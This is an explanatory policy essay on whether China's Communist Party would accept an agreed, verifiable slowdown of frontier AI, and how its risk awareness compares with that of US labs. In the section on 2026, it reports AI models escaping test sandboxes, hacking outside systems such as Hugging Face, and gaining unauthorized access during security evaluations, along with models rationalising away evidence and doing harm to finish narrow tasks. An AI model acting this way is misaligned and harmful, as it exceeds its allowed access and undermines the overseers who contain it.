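# Would China's Communist Party Accept an Agreed Slowdown of Frontier AI, and How Does Its Awareness of the Risk Compare with US Labs'?

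## What an agreed slowdown would mean, and who would decide in China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest of them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind. Since the summer of 2026, many people inside the American companies have argued that the world may need to slow this work down because the systems could become too capable for anyone to control. If only one country slowed down, the other might take the lead, so people want to know whether the Chinese Communist Party, which rules China and directs its government, would agree to a slowdown, and whether it takes the danger more or less seriously than the American companies do.

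### Four kinds of slowdown

People use the word "slowdown" for at least four proposals, and a government could accept one while rejecting the rest.

The bluntest form of slowdown is a halt. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that might end human existence, called on all labs to stop training new models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. No lab paused because, according to an essay in Lawfare, a law and security outlet, none could be confident that the others would follow. Newer proposals include some mechanism for stopping training. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. That would leave none for training new models. The group admits that companies could still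 stockpile training data to use after the halt, and that engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

A cap on training compute is milder. Compute is computing power, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Such a cap would forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. A company might have to devote 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. It would also have to publish the results of its safety research and most of the code. This would discourage it from passing off other research as safety work, because its competitors could use whatever it published.

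Pacing, the popular term in 2026, means coordinated limits on the speed of frontier development short of a full halt. It usually targets automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. One version would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The less AI contributes to research, the less this rule would slow companies down, so even people who doubt the more dramatic forecasts could accept it. Another version sets a ceiling on risk and has outside assessors judge whether each company stays under it. The group's example of a ceiling is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it concedes is enormously high by the standards of fields such as aviation.

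Finally, an agreement to delay releases would not restrict development, because a company can still use an unreleased model itself and train the next one. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Delay matters more for open-weight models, which Chinese developers favor, because anyone can download their trained parameters and nobody can recall them afterwards. Beijing could therefore accept delays in release, refuse all other limits, and still claim with some truth to have slowed AI down.

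Any of these becomes an *agreed* slowdown only under further conditions. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say a meaningful one would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. The parties would also have to settle what triggers the slowdown, what lifts it and who rules on disputes.

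### Loss of control and recursive self-improvement

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This can happen even if the system is not hostile. Engineers train a model by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, pushing it toward whatever scores well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and they only partly understand the result. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), compares the study of these systems to neuroscience. A model that behaved well in the situations its trainers tried may behave differently in situations they never thought of. OpenAI's main check is to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less.

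In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. They report that by May 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, while people still chose which problems to work on.

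The risk of losing control comes partly from speed. If each generation of models arrives before people can examine the last one, oversight becomes a formality. Models that build their successors may also pass on their faults, so the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand. None of this is certain. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that progress may stall for lack of chips, electricity or new ideas, though they think this is unlikely, and they note that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

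Chinese writers use "loss of control" more loosely. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found many different definitions in Chinese usage, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A Chinese official who warns of loss of control may not mean this scenario.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and on July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models reached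 the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to Fortune (2026), the earliest case dated from April, more than three months before Anthropic disclosed it.

Both people and models were at fault. In Anthropic's cases, a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, though Claude had been told there was no connection. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI's case is harder to blame on a security lapse, since its models got out through a flaw that nobody had known about. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the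 Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control might look like. Both companies paused some of their work, tightened their safeguards and then largely resumed.

Between the two disclosures, on July 28, employees of the leading American labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. More than 1,100 people signed within a day or so. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers on August 2, and the total was still just over 1,300 in September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a smaller request than a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,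 described it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. The signers did not specify those means. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests why competitors would ask a government to help restrain them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Countries can face the same dilemma, and Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, thought Beijing's response to the letter a more interesting question than Washington's. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent assumed that China would refuse. "We can't pause," he said on September 8. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." To judge whether he was right, we need to know who in China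 could make that decision.

### Who decides in China

China's ruling Communist Party ranks above its government, with Party committees inside state bodies and Party commissions above them. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, is at the top, together with the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior officials, and its smaller and more powerful Standing Committee. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan maps the part of this system that deals with AI and warns that an outsider's account of its internal politics is partly informed speculation.

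By his account, individual leaders are responsible for particular parts of AI policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission on cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, chairs the commission on science and technology. He Lifeng, a vice premier, runs economic talks with Washington and is Bessent's usual counterpart.

The State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang, is the executive branch of the government. It issues the major development plans, including the 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In its 2025 "AI+" policy, it called for faster AI adoption in virtually every industry over the following decade.

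The ministries and agencies underneath issue the binding rules. The most important for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has led in writing the rules and enforces them. It also serves as the office of Cai's commission, which puts it close to the top leadership. For years its main concern with AI was political content. Over roughly the past two years it has also begun to address other risks, such as cyberattacks and the behavior of AI agents. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the CAC and turns its general requirements into specific tests.

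The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is meant to keep regulation from holding back growth. Sheehan reports that party leaders asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, though they never announced this. One sign of this role is that the NDRC was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 regulation on generative AI, after the CAC. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of rank.

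Expert advisers have no formal power but do have some influence. The CAC's first draft of that regulation would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which nobody could do. Scholars held roundtables and published objections, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version included many of the suggestions. Safety-minded experts also pressed for a Chinese AI safety institute, which led to the 2025 launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a grouping of existing institutions. Sheehan cannot tell whether it has any power its members lacked.

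An agreement to slow frontier AI would affect growth, security, diplomacy and science policy, and no agency in this scheme is responsible for all four, so presumably only the Party's top leaders could decide on it. This is awkward for foreign negotiators because, as Sheehan notes, the officials best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to do so.

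### How much a Chinese text weighs

The Politburo deliberates in private, so outsiders infer its views from speeches and documents and can easily give too much weight to a striking sentence from a minor source.

A speech by Xi has no legal force, but officials throughout the system act on it. The Politburo holds a study session on a single subject roughly every six weeks, where outside experts lecture and Xi speaks, according to CSET, Toner's center at Georgetown. The session of April 2025 was only the second on AI, after one in 2018. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the fullest public account of Xi's remarks there is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, so outsiders are reading an official summary. Xi warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks, but lower officials responded to what he said about growth. When provincial leaders held meetings that year to carry out his instructions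 on AI, the Party secretary of Zhejiang pledged a new computing system and faster adoption, according to Lingua Sinica. Even a formal Party decision can take a long time to produce results. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's senior officials called for a system of AI safety supervision, and the Carnegie researchers saw no clear sign of a new safety institution for months.

Laws and regulations bind companies directly. China put off its plan for a comprehensive AI law while it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and most of the important rules are regulations from the CAC and partner ministries. These require developers to register their models and test them before release. Some provisions are formally binding but too vague to enforce, such as the requirement in the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms that platforms "actively transmit positive energy".

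TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a catalogue of risks. Its second version, from 2025, discusses at length extreme risks such as loss of human control. The index of official documents *China AI Policy*, from zh-ai-community, dates a third version to September 14, 2026. The Framework is not a regulation, but TC260 uses it as its agenda for technical standards, which developers' engineers test against. It is decent evidence of where regulation may be heading.

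*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is authoritative but is not a source of policy. In November 2026 it published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative an outlet. The blogger adds that some may take the essay for the journal's own view, and that it does not call for a slowdown.

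A Chinese scholar's remarks don't commit the government. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University writes that a typical paper by an expert close to the state explains a new technology, weighs its benefits against its risks and recommends a policy. A Fudan University commentary on Anthropic's idea of a conditional pause is advice of this kind, not Beijing's reply. Experts' ideas do reach policymakers, though. In an essay for CIRSD, Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" in which scholars and companies debate an idea before the bureaucracy writes it into rules. The newsletter ChinaTalk thought the account of the April 2025 Politburo study session echoed two safety-minded experts, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. But the lecturer at that session was Zheng Nanning, whom Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level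 CPC Politburo Study* credits with founding China's best-known contest for self-driving vehicles. A view that many experts repeat for years probably deserves more weight than any single remark.

### A ruling party and private companies

The Party is a different kind of organization from an American lab. It can make rules for every developer in China and punish those who break them, and it has to consider jobs, public order and military power as well as AI. A lab can restrain only itself, under policies it is free to rewrite. It also depends on investors and customers, so its executives' warnings about how powerful their product is may also serve as advertising.

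Risk awareness, for the Party or the labs, can mean what an actor says about a danger, what it writes into binding rules, or what it gives up to reduce the danger. An actor may do well on one of these and badly on another. Xi's warning to the Politburo and Pachocki's essay are both speech, so they can fairly be compared. A CAC testing requirement is a rule, and its nearest American counterpart may be a state law rather than anything a lab has written. Sacrifice is the hardest of the three to fake, and an agreed slowdown would require it of both sides, since they would have to run data centers below capacity and forgo training some models.

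## The case that Beijing would accept a slowdown

People who expect Beijing to make that sacrifice usually argue that the Party would do so out of self-interest rather than goodwill. The case below combines several authors' arguments, stated as strongly as possible.

1. The Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that nobody controls could end its rule as surely as a rebellion. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that even if the United States did not exist, China would have reason not to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches human abilities), "because they want to be in control".
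2. The model most likely to escape control is American. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, supposes that Beijing's greatest worry is a US lab that "rushes a new model out under intense competitive and investor pressure". A deal that slowed US labs would therefore protect the Party.
3. China is behind, and the loser of a race gains if everyone stops running. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, the supporter of a pause argues that "they're losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours".
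4. The Party can deliver what it signs, because Chinese companies have to obey it. An American lab answers to its investors.
5. Chinese officials have asked for global rules for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates their readiness to work with other countries on such rules to 2017 at the latest. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that campaigns for a halt.

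*Conclusion:* if Washington offered a slowdown that bound both countries, and each could check on the other, the Party would accept.

Few of these people would endorse the whole argument, and they want different things. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop all research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep building, but more slowly and in the open. The Center for American Progress, in a piece whose three authors include a China policy specialist, argues that Washington loses little by asking Beijing to agree, but doesn't predict that Beijing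 would.

Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organization Concordia AI in China, attacks the "flawed logic" of Americans who excuse their own inaction by saying that China does not care (Tse 2025). The American podcaster Nathan Labenz makes much the same complaint in *Nathan Goes to China*, a two-and-a-half-hour episode of Cognitive Revolution recorded after he spent two weeks in the country. Both argue against the claim that China would never slow down, which is easier than showing that it would.

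### Fear for the Party's rule

The argument from regime survival appeals to people who distrust Beijing because it assumes only that the Party is selfish. The Center for American Progress notes that the Party under Xi has crushed political threats, from Tibetan and Uyghur dissent to the Hong Kong demonstrations, and reasons that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Party too. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, likewise argues in Yicai's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that every country wants to stop AI from taking over, and that any country that found a way to do so would gladly share it. According to Chang and Hsiao of the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, Hinton also thinks that many Chinese officials understand this danger better than Western ones do. However, a government can share a safety technique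 without slowing AI development.

Tegmark's evidence is a story he heard from Elon Musk. In early 2023, Musk reportedly told Chinese officials that if anyone built AGI, the superintelligence, not the Party, would run China. Tegmark says some of the officials had not thought of this and reacted strongly, and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. China's foreign ministry was not available to comment on the story. The timing is weak evidence that the conversation prompted the regulations, because China's rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since 2022, and the 2023 regulation dealt largely with chatbot output to the public.

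The reasoning also has a gap, because a party that dreads uncontrolled AI will want a slowdown only if it doubts that it can control faster AI. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, acknowledges this condition, answering its own question with "Not if they understand the threat." It grants that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The supplement considers those odds badly wrong and argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would be suicide. But the Party will act on the odds it believes in. If it thinks its engineers and censors can cope, its wish to stay in power is a reason to supervise AI more tightly, but not to build less of it. It treated the internet that way, although many foreigners had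 expected it to have to choose between the internet and its grip on the country.

The fears the Party has shown so far are better reasons to supervise AI than to slow its development. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes officials who worry that chatbots' answers could lead people to question the Party. Their remedy was to filter the training data and make each chatbot pass an ideological test. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks of AI. One was a threat to the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). But *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that Chen's first concern was deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability, and that the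 essay does not mention human extinction. In these examples, the danger to the Party comes from people using AI.

The November essay in *Qiushi* about threats to human survival is some evidence for Tegmark's premise that the Party would fear AI as a threat to its rule. That premise would be much stronger if Xi or the Politburo adopted the essay's language, and much weaker if the leadership understood recursive self-improvement and still encouraged it. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports. If the Party feared for its rule as Tegmark imagines, it would presumably not let Zhipu decide whether to build such a model.

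### Fear of American labs

The second premise addresses a weakness in the first, which is that the Party does not need a treaty to restrain Chinese companies if it trusts its control over them. It has no control over OpenAI or Anthropic, and the two worst incidents of the summer were theirs. Only an agreement with Washington could slow those companies down.

The Center for American Progress presents this as a guess, writing that the Party "likely perceives" the danger this way and beginning the next sentence with "If true". It quotes no Chinese official saying so. The closest it comes is a post from the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. In the post, CCTV argues that Washington should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before it asks China to restrict its models. A government afraid of American models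 would demand this, but so would one that only wanted to burden its competitors.

In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, describes meetings in China with Party advisers, security strategists and the directors of AI labs. Each time, they first complained about export controls and then asked to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk". Beall writes that many of them understood that a dangerous system from a Chinese company would put Beijing at risk too. This supports the idea of a shared threat, which he thinks can hold an agreement together without any trust, but it fits less well with the claim that Beijing worries mainly about American labs. By his account, no one he met asked for a slowdown, and he does not want one either. He wants the United States to accelerate as hard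 as it can and cooperate only on AI weapons and runaway systems.

Refuting this premise would require showing that Chinese leaders regard the American warnings as a trick. Some people close to the state do talk that way. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, has warned that safety talks could serve the same purpose. These statements may be propaganda or bargaining. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which will provide a better test. If Beijing uses the channel to press for details of what went wrong inside American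 labs, it probably does fear such incidents.

### The gains from stopping while behind

Alexander's point about the losing side is sound but incomplete, because a slowdown can also keep that side behind. Even his supporter of a pause admits "it's not obvious that China would agree". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and concludes that Washington must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left Chinese officials wary of agreements with a technologically superior party. Beall encountered this wariness when he told a Chinese counterpart how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear cooperation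 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The premise holds for a deal that would let China catch up, or one so short that the gap hardly matters. It fails if Chinese leaders expect to win, or if they think the contest is about putting AI to use across the economy, where a lead in frontier models matters less.

### Power over companies

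China's government can give its developers orders that no American investor could overrule. But the fourth premise compares the Chinese government with an American company, when both parties to an agreement would be governments. And Washington has shown that it can restrain its labs when it wants to. The Center for American Progress notes that the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to accept a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

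Beijing's power over companies also doesn't guarantee that officials will use it as a treaty requires. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines how *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would work in China. The essay, by a participant in a policy exercise run by the AI safety group Apart Research, concludes that the plan would probably struggle there because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. The claim that Beijing has this power would be refuted if a Chinese lab, or a province that had invested in one, ignored an order from Beijing to stop a training run and went unpunished.

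The third and fourth premises are also in tension. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) finds that the Party uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts control when it feels strong. If so, the Party is least inclined to restrain its developers when it is behind, which is also when it is supposed to have the most to gain from a slowdown.

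### Nine years of calls for global rules

Public argument relies most on the fifth premise because it rests on statements by Chinese officials. David Krueger, a leading speaker at recent protests for a pause, says he concentrates on America because "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating". MIRI's memo is the fullest collection of evidence for such claims. Eight of its thirteen entries come from Chinese leaders, diplomats and official bodies, or from declarations and commitments that China joined. They include Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and a Chinese ambassador's wish that mankind be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The other five concern CnAISDA and individual scholars.

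None of the eight official entries contains an offer to develop AI more slowly. The ambassador wanted people to be able to switch a system off, which is compatible with building the next one as fast as possible. The only call for a pause in the memo is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed. Zeng is influential and a leader of CnAISDA, but his signature commits nobody else. At a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol, where Xue Lan also spoke, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* presents the event as a case for working together on risks that no country can manage alone.

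MIRI traces China's willingness back to 2017, citing that year's State Council plan for world leadership in AI. Calls for global governance can serve the goal of leadership. When Xi launched the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, he spoke first about openness, which the Center for American Progress says observers widely took to mean the open-weight models that China exports. Rules that promote such openness would spread AI faster. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Beijing's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one.

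MIRI has been careful in some respects. The July version of its memo introduced Xi's remark as a warning that AI "could escape human control", but MIRI dropped that description in the October update. It also added a September passage from TC260 on recursive self-improvement, which is closer to what American researchers fear than most of the older quotations. The memo claims only that China wants to coordinate on AI, and readers go beyond that claim when they infer that China would accept a slowdown.

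But the memo's October 13 update does not mention the events of mid-September. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on September 14 a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound governance. This was an official response to the idea of a slowdown itself.

Defenders of the argument can reply that Beijing was reacting to an essay by Dario Amodei that also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). No Chinese government would have welcomed that package. Washington was not offering a better one either. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety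 Debate?*). Beijing has therefore not had to answer the offer described in the conclusion, which is a slowdown proposed by the American government, binding on American companies and free of new limits on chips. If Beijing rejected that offer, the conclusion would be false, whichever premise was wrong.

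## The case that Beijing would refuse, and the case for narrow agreements only

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire expects Beijing to reject any such offer. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term and later led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council. He was writing just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, before the summer's incidents. Other, milder skeptics think Beijing would refuse a slowdown but would sign agreements on smaller matters such as accident alerts. People often confuse the two views, although they lead to different advice for an American negotiator.

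### Arms control by another name

McGuire's main premise is that the Chinese government would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, and it has long refused substantive arms-control agreements with the United States. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and who think that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Beall's Chinese counterpart evidently agreed, remarking that nuclear cooperation had not ended well for the Soviets. A negotiator who sees the Cold War this way will suspect that a proposal to slow down is a trap, especially when it comes from the country that leads in AI.

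McGuire also believes China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with a dangerous model. He put China eight months behind and thought its leaders expected to close the gap. His evidence is the only official dialogue on AI safety the two governments had held, in 2024. Washington sent technical experts to explain which risks it thought the countries shared, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire concludes that Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology, but one meeting is weak evidence for that. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, offer a more mundane explanation. They blame the makeup of the delegations and recommend that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts.

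McGuire argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis got Washington and Moscow past the same kind of suspicion by giving leaders on both sides a sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. Their negotiators had made no substantial progress on nuclear weapons before October 1962, when the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China was not a party to the crisis, and McGuire writes that its leaders have no similar experience to draw on. That is slightly overstated, since border fighting in 1969 made Chinese leaders fear a Soviet nuclear strike. But the scare led to no arms agreement, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept one on AI.

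A remark by Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggests that McGuire's point also applies to AI. Xu wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. Chinese developers, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Xu, but Thorbecke thinks speeding up is the wrong answer and expects a scare anyway. Nearly a thousand large language models compete in China, and developers there are investing heavily in agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face. The US-based Frontier Security has already reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. This was far less serious than a missile crisis, but it means that Chinese leaders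 will not always have to rely on American examples of the risk.

Optimists often cite as a success the 2024 agreement between the two governments that a human, not an AI, would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls the agreement sensible but expects it to remain "a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. On November 20, 2026, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This partly tests McGuire's prediction, since the new agreement is broader than he thought possible. But it still lets both armies use as much AI as they like, provided a person takes part, so it does not show that either would give up an advantage.

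McGuire does not think Beijing will refuse forever. He thinks three things could change its mind: looser export controls that let China catch up, an AI disaster that frightens its leaders, or a much larger American lead. He recommends pursuing the larger lead, and estimates that tighter controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four months because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. If Chinese leaders then saw American AI pulling away and feared it, he argues, they would welcome talks that put even modest limits on it. Alexander similarly argues that the loser of a race gains if everyone stops, but McGuire thinks the loser must first be far behind.

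McGuire admits that under his plan China would come to the talks with little leverage, a position that Chinese officials associate with the unequal treaties. They might accept out of fear of American AI, as he predicts, or they might put more money into their own chips and wait. McGuire gives no example of China accepting limits under such pressure, and his evidence about its attitude to arms control suggests that it would resist.

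### Slowdown as containment

McGuire also shows, without meaning to, why Beijing suspects the motives behind American safety proposals. He wants a safety agreement, but his first step toward it is a "maximum pressure" campaign against China's AI industry. Amodei's September essay also mixed safety with competition against China. He announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic but warned of "significant national security risk" if Chinese companies eventually pulled ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Qi, in the Global Times, describes the essay as a defense of the American lead presented as a plea for safety.

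That reading is understandable, since Amodei did ask for both. But the Chinese experts apply it equally to Americans who oppose a slowdown, such as US House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. If the experts see containment both in American support for a slowdown and in American opposition to one, we can't use that charge to predict which offer Beijing would reject. The experts also warn that zero-sum thinking could split the global AI supply chain, and they call for more coordination among major economies.

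Beijing's suspicion that the United States wants to contain China is a good reason for it to reject a slowdown that comes with new chip controls. That suspicion is a much weaker reason to reject a slowdown that constrains American labs at least as much as Chinese ones, since a Chinese negotiator could present such a deal at home as a way to contain the United States.

The charge of "fear-mongering" is separate because it concerns the size of the danger, not the motives of the people who warn of it. Chinese officials may well believe both that the danger is real and that Americans are exploiting it. TC260 dated the third version of its Framework the same day that the foreign ministry's spokesman used the phrase. In it, as Thorbecke notes, TC260 warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asks whether this could exceed human control. TC260 also issued the document in English, so it evidently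 wanted foreigners to read it.

### "We can't pause"

Bessent used the expected refusal to argue that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't." His argument has two unstated assumptions: that China would press on whatever Washington did, and that the United States would find it intolerable to stand still meanwhile. If we grant the second, his argument works against a unilateral pause, since China would probably keep going if American labs stopped on their own. But the proposal under discussion in 2026 was for both countries to slow down together, on terms that each could check. Nobody had put that proposal to Beijing, so Bessent was assuming China's answer.

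What he could observe fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it fits an assurance game equally well. In an assurance game, each side would rather stop together than race, but would rather race than stop alone. Two countries in either game will race as long as neither expects the other to hold back, so we cannot tell which game this is from the fact that China is racing. A credible offer of joint restraint would help to show which it is, because it changes what the other side wants to do in an assurance game, but changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma unless it comes with penalties for cheating.

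In Bessent's defense, he meets Chinese officials regularly and may have heard a refusal in private. The foreign ministry's dismissal of the American debate, six days after he spoke, also made his guess look better. But he has not been consistent about what Beijing wants. In May he said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). By early October he was preparing to propose an emergency notification system to the Chinese, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). These positions are consistent only if he thinks Beijing will agree to some things but not to a pause, which is the milder of the two skeptical views.

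The Center for American Progress points out that his remark is ambiguous. Chinese cooperation could change his mind if Chinese unwillingness is really what stops him, but otherwise he would presumably find another reason not to slow down. Trump's statements point to another reason. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September, while playing down the need to slow development. At a regional summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi was not offering a slowdown either, but an American government that does not want to slow down cannot blame its pace entirely on a Chinese refusal.

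American companies have acted as if they can slow down on their own. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scaled back some of his company's development, as Amodei did at Anthropic, and neither waited for a Chinese commitment. Thorbecke argued in an earlier column that the strongest pressure on these companies since ChatGPT has come from one another. If she is right, Washington could relieve much of that pressure by regulating only American labs, whatever China did.

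Beijing has made no offer that would prove Bessent wrong. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at one of China's leading universities, complained that Beijing had set out no clear public agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the Americans to shape most of the proposals. The evidence up to December 2026 therefore supports only the weaker claim that neither government has asked the other to slow down on equal terms, and that each can cite the other's remarks as a reason not to ask.

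### What the two countries could sign instead

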